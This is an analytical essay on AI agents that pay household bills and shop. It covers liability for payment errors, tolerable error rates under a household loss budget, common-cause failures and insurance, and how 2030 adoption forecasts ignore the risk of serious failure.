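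The provider can probably prevent many agent errors at a lower cost than anyone else. A provider with a million users can fix a fault for all of them at once, and it sees hundreds of thousands of wrong payments a year if users report them. A household can't inspect the model and sees only one wrong payment every few years.

Making providers liable for wrong payments would also give them a financial reason to make their agents more reliable. With average bills and purchases, the example household's 300 payments a year come to about $95,000. If each wrong payment lost its full value, a provider that covered the losses would pay about $95 a year per household at a 0.1% error rate and $950 at 1%. The provider of the less reliable agent would have to fix it, charge more or stop offering the service.

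Critics worry about the cost. Even $95 a year would raise the subscription price for every user, including people who check their payments carefully. The losses could also come all at once. If a faulty update made a million households each repeat one average payment, the duplicates would total about $318 million, more than three years of ordinary errors for those households at a 0.1% error rate. Payees would return much of the money, but a small company might fail before it arrived. Liability could therefore leave the market to a few large providers and make a common-cause failure at any one of them worse.

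Another objection is that people would delegate carelessly if someone else paid for the mistakes. Britain faced the same objection when it made banks reimburse scam victims, and the regulator responded with limits. Banks can make most customers pay the first £100 of a loss and can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent. The regulator also cut the planned maximum reimbursement from £415,000 to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. Similar limits would probably work for agents, although a £100 excess would leave the household paying for most small errors.

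False claims are harder to deal with. A user whose plans change could say the agent booked the wrong weekend. Signed mandates would help if the user had specified the dates, but Wagman notes that a signature can't prove the agent understood the user's preferences. If the instruction was "somewhere near the beach", it is hard to tell whether a hotel 40 minutes away was the agent's mistake.

Most bill payments don't have this problem, because an outsider can compare the payment with the invoice. A provider could promise to refund duplicate payments, payments that don't match the bill, and payments to an account the payee never gave, while excluding disputes about taste. But OpenAI and the other companies writing the standards have little reason to volunteer for this because, as Wagman observes, each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

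## A ten-year loss budget for one household

If the household bears most of the losses itself, it needs a way to decide how many errors are too many. Three wrong payments in ten years might take a few phone calls to fix, or they might lose the household a house deposit.

### Three standards

A household could reject any agent that makes more errors than the person who pays the bills now (the human benchmark). It could accept any agent whose expected losses are worth less than the time it saves (the time test). Or it could limit the chance of a loss it couldn't recover from (the ruin cap).

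The human benchmark suits people who are careful with their own bills or who look after someone else's. A daughter who manages her father's money wouldn't want to explain an error that he would never have made. An agent needs an error rate of about 0.1% to match a careful person, but about 1% is enough to match someone who forgets a card bill three times a year. Most people are probably closer to the careful end, since Foster and colleagues found that only 8% of credit card holders paid a late fee in 2024.

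Economists and companies that sell agents would tend to favour the time test. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a business version, in which automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk.

The ruin cap matters most to people with few savings. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that 63% of US adults would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent. The average bill is $418, so for many of the other 37%, one misdirected payment could mean borrowing money or missing another bill. Investors face a similar choice. *Comment* (2009), a note on portfolio theory, contrasts Markowitz's aim of maximising expected utility with Roy's "safety-first" rule, which minimises the probability of disaster.

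The three standards can conflict. An agent that makes ten duplicate payments, all of which the payees refund, fails the careful-person benchmark but passes the time test and the ruin cap. An agent that handles every bill correctly but has a 1% chance of losing the house deposit would pass the careful-person benchmark and perhaps the time test, but would fail any reasonable ruin cap.

### Setting the budget

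Americans aged 15 and over spend an average of 0.03 hours a day on financial management, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-1. Time spent in detailed primary activities*. That is about 110 hours per person over ten years, though rounding means it could be from 91 to 128. Financial management covers more than paying bills, but if an agent takes over half of it for two adults, it saves them about 110 hours together, worth $2,200 at $20 an hour.

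Approving every payment would use up 25 of those hours and reduce the benefit to $1,700. A $200 monthly subscription also costs $24,000 over the decade, so an agent at that price fails the time test unless the household would pay for the subscription anyway.

An agent whose losses equal the whole benefit leaves the household no better off. Suppose the household instead sets a loss budget, B, of $100 for the decade. It makes N payments and loses an average of L on each error that nobody corrects. If, as before, checks catch a share d of errors and someone puts right a share r of the rest, the highest tolerable error rate is

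p = B / (N × L × (1 − d)(1 − r)).

To keep expected losses to about $100 over 3,000 payments, with an average loss of $150 per error, the agent can make errors on at most 0.022% of payments without safeguards. If checks catch 90% of errors and the household recovers the money from 80% of the rest, only 2% of errors cause a lasting loss, and the tolerable error rate rises to 1.1%.

All the inputs are illustrative. The $150 average loss per error is close to the average US consumer payment of $141 reported in *2025 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster and Hitczenko, 2026). This household's average payment is $318, because more of its payments are bills, but a late payment often costs only a fee. The average loss would be about $150 if two in five errors lost the full payment and the rest cost a $32 late fee.

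| What changes from the example | Highest error rate, no safeguards | Highest error rate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.022% | 1.1% |
| Average loss is $318 | 0.010% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 payments a year | 0.0067% | 0.33% |
| 600 payments in ten years, the rest automatic | 0.11% | 5.6% |
| Budget is $2,200 | 0.49% | 24% |

The safeguards make the largest difference and are the hardest input to estimate. If checks catch 80% of errors and the household recovers half of the rest, the $100 budget allows an error rate of 0.22% instead of 1.1%. In the earlier example with 27 obvious errors and three plausible ones, the budget allows a rate of 0.34%, rather than the 1.4% calculated from the average values of d and r.

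The 24% in the last row is far too high to accept in practice. An agent with that error rate would get more than 700 payments wrong, and the household would have to sort them out. The formula allows such a high rate because it includes only lost money. Suppose the household spends ten minutes on each error that checks catch and two hours on each one they miss, whether or not it recovers the money. For every 100 errors, it then spends $300 worth of time on the 90 that are caught and $400 worth on the ten that are missed. It also loses $300 on the two payments it can't recover. The total is $10 per error, of which only $3 is lost money. Including the time lowers the tolerable error rate for a $100 budget from 1.1% to 0.33%.

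### One large transfer

Suppose the household sends a $60,000 house deposit to a new payee once in the decade. If the agent has a 1% chance of getting that transfer wrong, and nobody could recover the money, the expected loss is $600. The expected loss on 3,000 routine payments, with a 0.1% error rate and $150 lost per error, is $450.

The two together come to $1,050, which is less than the agent's $1,700 benefit, so the agent still passes the time test. But the household could make the transfer itself in half an hour, at a cost of $10, and remove more than half of the expected loss. The household should therefore apply the time test to each kind of payment separately, and let the agent make a payment only if the expected loss is below the value of the time saved.

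| Payment | Number in ten years | Time saved on each | Cost of an uncorrected error | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bill or purchase | 2,654 | 2 min ($0.67) | $190 | 0.35% |
| Changed bill | 300 | 3 min ($1.00) | $390 | 0.26% |
| New payee or account | 45 | 10 min ($3.33) | $1,850 | 0.18% |
| Large one-off transfer | 1 | 30 min ($10.00) | $60,000 | 0.017% |

These limits assume no safeguards. The times add up to about 110 hours, and the costs are again illustrative:

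- An error on a routine payment costs $150 and two hours of the household's time.
- A changed bill is one with a new amount, due date or layout. One error in ten lets an insurance policy lapse, and there is a 2% chance of an uninsured $100,000 loss before anyone notices. That adds $200 to the average cost.
- A wrong account number misdirects four monthly payments of $418. The household also pays three late fees and spends four hours on the problem.

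Insurance premiums need a stricter error limit than other changed bills. If every error on a premium causes a lapse, the average error costs about $2,200 and the highest acceptable error rate falls to about 0.05%. A $60 premium can therefore need more checking than a $400 electricity bill.

The table also assumes that a person would make no errors, which isn't realistic. To correct for this, the household can add its own error rate to each limit. Someone who gets 0.14% of routine payments wrong could accept an error rate of 0.49% from the agent. For the house deposit, a careful person's rate of 0.04% would raise the limit to about 0.06%.

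An agent that gets 0.1% of every kind of payment wrong passes the first three rows and fails the last. If it gets 1% of changed bills wrong, it should ask about those as well. If it gets 1% of every kind wrong, it fails every row and depends entirely on its safeguards.

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that checking only the riskiest actions works. They compared ways of choosing which of 1,000 real coding-agent runs to review. One method reviewed only the 18.8% of runs where the expected saving exceeded the cost of review, while a panel of AI reviewers intervened in 51.3%. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases was the same under both. The researchers estimated the dollar losses themselves because insurers have few real claims for agent errors. They also found that whether an action could be undone mattered most to their risk score, but they had built the score to give reversible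 actions little weight.

For a large transfer, the ruin cap can be stricter than the time test. A household that accepts a one-in-10,000 chance of losing its deposit needs an error rate of 0.01% after checks. If the agent's error rate is 0.1%, a phone call to the solicitor, on a number the household already had, would have to catch 90% of errors.

If a $400 loss would ruin the household, the ruin cap also matters a lot for routine bills. Suppose a fifth of errors involve more than $400, and the household wants at most a 1% chance that one of these goes uncorrected in ten years. With safeguards that leave 2% of errors uncorrected, the agent can get at most 0.083% of payments wrong, compared with 1.1% under the $100 budget. A wealthier household could reasonably use an agent that a poorer one should turn down, even if their bills were identical.

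### Ten million households

A provider with ten million such households handles three billion payments a year. At a 0.1% error rate, its agents make three million errors a year, or about 8,200 a day. If the errors are independent, the daily number falls between about 8,000 and 8,400 on 95% of days. With no safeguards, and at $150 per error, the errors cost $450 million a year, or $45 per household. An insurer could charge slightly more than that and be fairly sure of covering the claims.

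Suppose a faulty update makes every agent lose $150 on the same day, leaving the provider facing $1.5 billion in losses. If this has a 1% chance of happening each year, it adds only 0.1 errors to the three that each household should expect in a decade, so a household deciding whether to use the agent could almost ignore it.

An insurer can't, because adding customers doesn't spread this risk. If q is the chance of a common failure in a given year, Xu and colleagues' model implies that, as the number of households grows, the variance of the average loss per household approaches

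q(1 − q) × (average loss in a year with the failure − average loss in a normal year)².

Here the averages are $195 and $45, so the standard deviation settles at about $15 per household, or $150 million in total. Independent errors have a standard deviation of $82 for one household but less than three cents per household across ten million. Pooling nearly eliminates the variation from independent errors but doesn't reduce the variation from the common failure.

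The insurer therefore has to hold capital for losses that will probably never happen, and charge for it. Xu and colleagues add a share of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases to the premium. In their simulations, a heavy charge of this kind raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

Past claims are little help in setting that charge. If a common failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records contain none, and those records would look the same if the failure were impossible.

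Ordinary software has already caused a failure like this. On 23 April 2021, the payment company ACI Worldwide used real customer data to test its systems and sent the test files into the ACH network. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the files started about 1.4 million unauthorised withdrawals, worth $2.3 billion, from the accounts of nearly 500,000 homeowners. At one bank, about 7,300 customers saw their available balances fall by more than $10,000 overnight.

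That is about 2.8 wrong payments per homeowner. Spread over 3,000 payments in ten years, it would be an error rate of 0.09%, about the same as for an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. But these errors came on one day and averaged more than $4,600 per homeowner.

The lasting losses were much smaller than the withdrawals. The mortgage company said only about 100 borrowers paid fees for insufficient funds, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB fines ACI Worldwide $25 million for mortgage servicing error*. ACI paid the CFPB a $25 million penalty, and CSBS's *State Regulators Settle with ACI Payments, Inc. for Unauthorized Transactions* lists another $20 million in state fines. The $45 million total is about 2% of the money withdrawn. A failure shared by many households is in one respect easier to reverse than scattered errors, because everyone notices it at once. But a family whose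 balance drops by $10,000 may need the money before the bank returns it.

AI agents could fail together on a larger scale because so many use the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of business deployments. It also reports that most developers keep another company's model ready as a backup, and that each company runs several kinds of model. These measures should help if one model stops working, but they help less if the models share a mistake, as in *Bank-World*.

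Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who contributed to that report, makes the same distinction in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. He says insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from one upstream failure. Trout's firm sells AI insurance, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated for that reason.

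Losses from household payments alone probably wouldn't overwhelm insurers. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer at least limited cover for catastrophes of up to $50 billion, far more than the $1.5 billion in this example. A fault that affects the same model in banks, hospitals and shops on the same day would be harder to cover. For losses that private insurers can't absorb, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents.

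### If the agent improves

So far the error rate has stayed the same for ten years, which is unlikely. If it starts at p₀ and each year's rate is g times the one before, the expected number of errors at 300 payments a year is

300 × p₀ × (1 − g^10) / (1 − g).

| Change in the error rate each year, starting at 1% | Errors in ten years | Share in the first three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30% |
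| Falls by 20% | 13 | 55% |
| Falls by 50% | 6 | 88% |
| Falls by 75% | 4 | 98% |

The Weibull curve implies roughly a 75% annual fall if time horizons keep growing tenfold a year. As a rough check from actual use, Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents of misuse and harmful output, relative to the amount of AI use, fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, or 56% a year. They warn that the data are noisy, and few of the incidents resemble a wrong payment. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more costly, so losses may fall more slowly than errors.

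If the error rate halves every year, the household can accept a starting rate five times as high for the same budget. Without safeguards, the $100 budget then allows a rate of 0.11% in the first year instead of 0.022%. By the tenth year, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0002%.

Waiting may be better than accepting the higher starting rate. An agent that starts with a 1% error rate and halves it every year makes three of its six errors in the first year. A household that waits a year avoids those three errors but gives up about 11 hours of saved time, worth $220. Waiting is worthwhile without safeguards, because the three errors would cost $450. The safeguards that reduce the average cost to $10 per error would bring that down to $30, so the household would do better to start now.

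The household's riskiest payments may also come early. The household sets up 25 of its 45 payee accounts at the start, when the agent's error rate is highest. If that rate starts at 1% and halves each year, those 25 accounts would produce about 86% of the account numbers saved incorrectly over the decade. The timing of the house deposit matters even more, because at these rates the expected loss on it falls from $600 in the first year to less than $5 in the eighth.

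## Adoption forecasts and what they assume about failure

In late 2025, two consultancies and an investment bank forecast that AI agents would be involved in hundreds of billions of dollars of US shopping a year by 2030. These forecasts, and four others about agents that buy, pay or make decisions, include no error rate, no loss rate and no scenario in which a serious failure slows adoption. The omission matters less for some of the forecasts, because they count purchases in which an agent gives advice and a person pays.

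### What the forecasts count

The largest retail forecast comes from the consultancy McKinsey. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025), in *The agentic commerce opportunity*, estimate that agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of US consumer retail revenue by 2030, and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. The figures cover goods but not services, so they leave out most of a household's bills. According to a footnote, the estimates use US Census data and predicted adoption rates, but McKinsey doesn't give the rates, so readers can't check the calculation.

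McKinsey repeated these figures in 2026. In January, *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) said that agents could "mediate" the same $3 trillion to $5 trillion. In April, *ICSC McKinsey Company Release Shopping in the Age of AI*, a press release for McKinsey's joint report with the shopping-centre trade body ICSC, again gave a figure of up to $1 trillion for the US. Axios' *AI is changing shopping* (2026) covered that report and noted that AI helps shoppers narrow their options but doesn't make the final decision.

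Mahajan and colleagues also divide shopping into six levels of delegation:

- At level 0, a subscription sends the same coffee every month, with no AI.
- At level 1, an agent compares products.
- At level 2, it fills a basket for the shopper to approve.
- At level 3, it buys without asking, within rules such as a maximum price.
- At level 4, it works towards a standing goal, such as keeping household essentials under $300 a month.
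- At level 5, agents negotiate with one another.

ChatGPT Wallet, which asks for approval for each purchase, is at level 2. An agent that pays a household's bills unsupervised would be at level 3 or 4. McKinsey doesn't say how much of the trillions it forecasts falls at each level, so most of that total could be purchases that people approve themselves.

Bain, another consultancy, expects $300 billion to $500 billion in the US by 2030, or 15% to 25% of online sales. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) counts purchases that agents have "initiated, influenced, or completed", but leaves out those where AI only helped with the search. In its conclusion, Bain says AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions", which is a much stronger claim, because the forecast includes sales where an agent only recommended a product. In those sales, the agent can't send money to the wrong account because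 it doesn't make the payment.

Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) forecasts that AI agents will handle $190 billion to $385 billion in purchases, or 10% to 20% of US online sales. The bank considers 10% likely and 20% optimistic. It describes agents that anticipate regular purchases "with minimal user intervention", but doesn't say how many purchases a person would approve.

The percentages from Bain and Morgan Stanley both imply total US online sales of about $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's $1 trillion would be about half of that. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than disagreement about how fast agents will spread, since McKinsey's figure covers all retail and could include things people choose with an agent and buy in a shop.

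In October 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would be intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, with more than $15 trillion passing through "AI agent exchanges". It also predicted that 20% of monetary transactions would be programmable by 2030, meaning that each payment would carry its own conditions of use. Four months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

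That June release also forecast that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028. If that is right, people will probably still decide most of the 90% of purchases expected to involve agents. Gartner doesn't explain the split between purchases decided by agents and those decided by people.

The seventh forecast has already reached its deadline. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout. It uses the narrowest definition of the seven, because it counts only sales that go through an agent's checkout.

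Most of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. McKinsey and Bain advise retailers on AI, Morgan Stanley's clients invest in the internet companies involved, and Gartner sells research to technology managers. McKinsey says nobody outside the firm commissioned its work. Gartner can profit from warnings as well as from optimism, so it has no clear incentive to forecast high numbers. But a forecast deserves less weight when the firm that made it sells advice about the market and doesn't publish its calculation.

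### The same questions for each forecast

| Forecast | What it counts | Method given | Who pays for errors | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumacher and colleagues: $3–5 trillion worldwide by 2030 | Goods bought with an agent's help | Census data and unpublished adoption rates | Calls the law unclear | Mentioned |
| Bain: $300–500 billion in the US by 2030 | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete | None | Not covered | Absent |
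| Morgan Stanley: $190–385 billion in the US by 2030 | Online spending through agents; approval not specified | A consumer survey; calculation not shown | Not covered | Absent |
| Gartner: 90% of business purchases by 2028 | Purchases with an agent as intermediary; approval not specified | None | Not covered | Absent |
| Gartner: 20% of transactions by 2030 | Payments with built-in conditions | None | Not covered | Security flaws mentioned |
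| Gartner: over 40% of agent projects cancelled by end of 2027 | Company projects | None for this figure | Not covered | Weak risk controls named as a cause |
| State of AI Report: over 5% of a major retailer's online sales by 2026 | Sales through agentic checkout | The report's own judgement | Not covered | Absent |

McKinsey discusses failure the most. Schumacher and colleagues warn that "a single faulty prompt can trigger a cascade of unintended consequences", and that small errors can grow when agents are connected. They describe a "liability vacuum" in the US and ask whether agents can backtrack. They say that progress towards the $3 trillion to $5 trillion depends heavily on how well companies deal with such problems, but they give no lower figure for the case where companies deal with them badly.

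Bain treats trust mainly as a matter of time. It says most shoppers aren't yet comfortable letting AI handle a whole purchase, and expects agents to become routine "once consumer trust and infrastructure click into place". Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak says companies need to develop products and "consumer habits have to evolve". Neither firm discusses what would happen if trust fell.

Gartner predicts that security flaws in programmable money "will erode trust and prompt new regulatory frameworks", but doesn't say how much they would reduce the 20% figure. Gartner's *AI's Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think* lists the $15 trillion purchasing forecast next to a forecast about legal claims over deaths, under the heading "AI-driven decision automation risks catastrophic loss", but doesn't connect the two.

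### What agents bought in 2026

Agents accounted for very little spending during the year's busiest shopping weekend. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed in the same period of 2025. Agents' share of retail spending could be somewhat higher, because Stripe's total includes payments unrelated to shopping.

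*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a lower estimate of about one order in 6,150 placed by agents. The two estimates are roughly consistent, because agents' orders seem to be larger than average. The average agent order on the network of Forter, which sells fraud prevention to shops, was $218, compared with $98 for a direct purchase. At those values, one order in 6,150 is about one dollar in 2,800.

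Reported growth in agent shopping varies widely. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many as in the first week of September. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, says that agents sold 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday, but Ehsan notes in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (2026) that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. Forter counts only orders that an agent completes, including the payment. If Shopify also counts purchases by people whom an agent sent to a shop, its 2025 total would have been much larger, which would explain the slower growth.

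Agents' share of online sales would have to grow 200-fold, or multiply by 3.8 each year, to rise from 0.05% in 2026 to Morgan Stanley's 10% in 2030. It would have to multiply by 4.5 each year to reach 20%, and by 4.7 to reach Bain's 25%. At Shopify's rate of 3.3 times a year, the share would be about 6% in 2030. At Forter's rate, it would reach 10% in little more than a year, but growth from almost nothing rarely continues at the same pace. Completed purchases in 2026 are therefore far below the 2030 forecasts, but they don't rule those forecasts out.

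State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* grades the 5% forecast a miss, having found no major retailer that had passed the threshold. It mentions that Instinct's founder reported about $1 billion in annual transactions, which is roughly 0.5% of Morgan Stanley's lower figure for 2030.

If sales that AI influenced count towards McKinsey's forecast, it could come true even if agents hardly ever paid for anything. Manic reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy. Bain quotes an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced $3 billion of US sales on Black Friday 2025, which is 150 times what agents ordered through Stripe over the whole Black Friday weekend a year later.

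### Would people let an agent pay?

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

If only that 23% let agents pay, and they spent as much online per person as everyone else, agents would have to handle 43% of that group's online spending to reach 10% of the market, and 87% to reach 20%. Bain's upper figure of 25% would be impossible. The higher forecasts therefore require more people to trust agents with payments, or many people to use agents that ask for approval.

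Morgan Stanley estimates from a survey that 23% of Americans had bought something "via AI" in the previous month, but most of them had probably asked a chatbot for advice and then paid in the usual way. If each of them had let an agent complete just one purchase, agents would have made about one in 39 of the country's remote purchases, based on the Federal Reserve's average of 8.9 per person per month. Manic's figure a year later is one order in 6,150.

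People have some reason to be cautious. Wahba describes a test in which Visa asked 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask basic questions, such as whether the television had to work with games.

These were mostly failures to choose the right product, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would pay the wrong amount on an electricity bill. They could still affect whether people let an agent pay their bills, because someone whose agent bought the wrong television is unlikely to trust it with the rent.

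Mahajan and colleagues expect people to delegate fastest when purchases are repetitive and mistakes would cause little regret, as with groceries. They cite Amazon's scheduled deliveries, which about 23% of the company's US shoppers used in 2024, as evidence that people will automate a purchase if it is reliable and easy to reverse. They expect luxury goods and other purchases that people care about to have a "ceiling of delegation" that better technology won't remove.

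Household bills are hard to place in this scheme. They are repetitive and tedious, which should make people keen to delegate them. But even a small bill can be a high-regret payment, because missing a $60 insurance premium can end the coverage.

### What happened to driverless cars

Bain compares shopping agents to driverless taxis, which took more than a decade to reach the general public. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in 2020, only in part of the Phoenix area. That is slower than Bain suggests when it describes the taxis as going from science fiction to routine "seemingly overnight".

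One accident also stopped a major competitor. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the accident. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

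A payment agent could fail in a similar way. If an update made one company's agent empty thousands of bank accounts, card networks could stop issuing it payment tokens the same day, and banks and shops could block it. Such a failure might hurt adoption more than years of scattered errors, even if it lost less money in total, because many people would hear about it at once.

Waymo kept running its driverless taxis after the Cruise accident and later expanded to more cities. Likewise, if one payment agent failed for a reason specific to that agent, its users might switch to another company. But if several companies' agents used the same faulty model, the whole market could stop.

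Unlike injuries from driving, mistaken payments can be refunded, which also favours the forecasts. The homeowners affected by ACI Worldwide's $2.3 billion of mistaken withdrawals in 2021 got most of the money back, and Americans kept paying their mortgages electronically.

### Why adoption could grow despite errors

People already use payment systems that regularly lose money to fraud. According to the Nilson Report, a trade publication, card fraud costs between 6 and 7 cents for every $100 spent worldwide. Cardholders accept this largely because they seldom pay for it themselves. An agent that got 0.1% of payments wrong would misdirect 10 cents per $100 before any recoveries, if those payments were of average size. Ordinary errors at that rate wouldn't stop people from using agents if someone else covered the losses.

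Nobody has clearly agreed yet to accept liability for agents' payment errors. One open forecast in the State of AI Report is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule for agent purchases by its 2027 edition. Such a rule would assign liability, though not necessarily to the agent's provider. If it protected users, it could increase adoption even if agents didn't become more accurate.

Approval also lets people adopt agents before the agents are reliable enough to work alone. A shopper who checks the basket can use an agent that chooses the wrong television two times out of five, because rejecting a bad suggestion takes little time. Bain expects people to delegate purchases like a four-pack of batteries to agents first, and Morgan Stanley expects groceries to lead. Buying the wrong batteries isn't a serious mistake, even if nobody checks the order.

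Companies also have reasons to promote adoption. Landymore reports that Meta offers its Muse agents for free and hopes to cover the running costs with fees on the agents' purchases. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, calls agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and says that people who try it seem to come back. Stripe benefits from more agent purchases, but if Tedeschi is right about repeat use, one bad weekend is weak evidence about adoption in 2030.

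Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low, which also suggests caution about dismissing high adoption forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models had reached it by April.

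In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she thought more than 100 hours was likely.

Although some forecasts have been too low, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for several benchmarks were close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points.

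Almost all of the predictions in Todd's review were about what AI can do or how much money AI companies make. The closest to adoption was a forecasting panel's estimate of the share of work tasks that people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected 4%, but the figure was 5.7%. However, help with a work task is closer to advice about a television than to unsupervised payment. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, so they may be better at judging how slowly habits change than how quickly models improve.

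The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 78 predictions since 2018. It has graded 69 of them itself, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and says the misses had more to do with timing than direction. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The report says this was a miss after one year but came true later. The 5% checkout forecast may also come true later than predicted.

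### Which numbers would a serious failure change?

None of the seven forecasts models a rare, costly failure. How much this matters depends on how many of the counted purchases need an agent to pay without approval, and on how fast adoption has to grow to meet the forecasts.

Morgan Stanley's forecast seems the most sensitive to delay of the three retail ones, because the share it forecasts grows 3.8 times a year and most of the growth comes at the end. If a scandal stopped growth for one year, the bank's likely figure for 2030 would fall from $190 billion to about $50 billion, and its optimistic figure would fall from $385 billion to about $86 billion. Both are far below the bottom of its range. Growth will probably slow as agents become common, so a delay late in the decade would reduce the total by less. But even if sales were only doubling each year by then, a lost year would halve the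 total.

The bank's central figure could still be right. If there is a 20% chance of such a one-year stop before 2030, the average of the possible outcomes falls from $190 billion to about $162 billion, but the most likely outcome doesn't change. The low end of the bank's range, however, is too high. It is $190 billion, and a quite plausible failure would leave the market at about a quarter of that.

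How vulnerable Bain's forecast is to payment failures depends on which of its two descriptions is right. If agents only influence most of the 15% to 25%, payment failures would do limited harm, since people could keep taking agents' advice and enter their own card details. If agents complete a quarter of all transactions, the forecast is even more vulnerable than Morgan Stanley's.

McKinsey's totals probably depend the least on payment errors, though it discusses them at length, because much of what it counts could be sales where the agent only gave advice. Widespread bad or dishonest recommendations would threaten those totals more. But no one can say how many of the trillions are at risk unless McKinsey publishes how they are split between its levels of delegation.

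Individual payments matter more to Gartner's 90% forecast than their number. A company can lose far more on one invoice than a household does in ten years, and businesses can use their procurement rules to ban agents overnight. At a 0.1% error rate, $15 trillion of purchases would include about $15 billion of wrong payments a year, if errors were of average size. Companies might tolerate that as a running cost, but a single fault that paid thousands of suppliers twice would be harder to accept, and the 2028 deadline would leave little time to recover from it.

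The 20% forecast is less sensitive, because a payment can have built-in conditions without involving an agent. Such conditions might even become more popular after a failure, since a payment that only the water company can collect is safer than one that an agent can send anywhere.

Gartner's cancellation forecast is the only one that would become more likely to come true after a serious failure. Gartner attributes the cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value or "inadequate risk controls", but doesn't estimate how many each will cause. A company that cancels a project because its controls are weak may have prevented a failure, so a high cancellation rate wouldn't necessarily be bad for the people whose money the agents would have handled.

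The State of AI Report's 5% forecast did not come true, even though no major payment failure occurred. Its forecasts for 2027 include a common-cause failure, though in the stock market rather than in payments. The report predicts that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal move in a share price on many people's AI agents placing similar orders.
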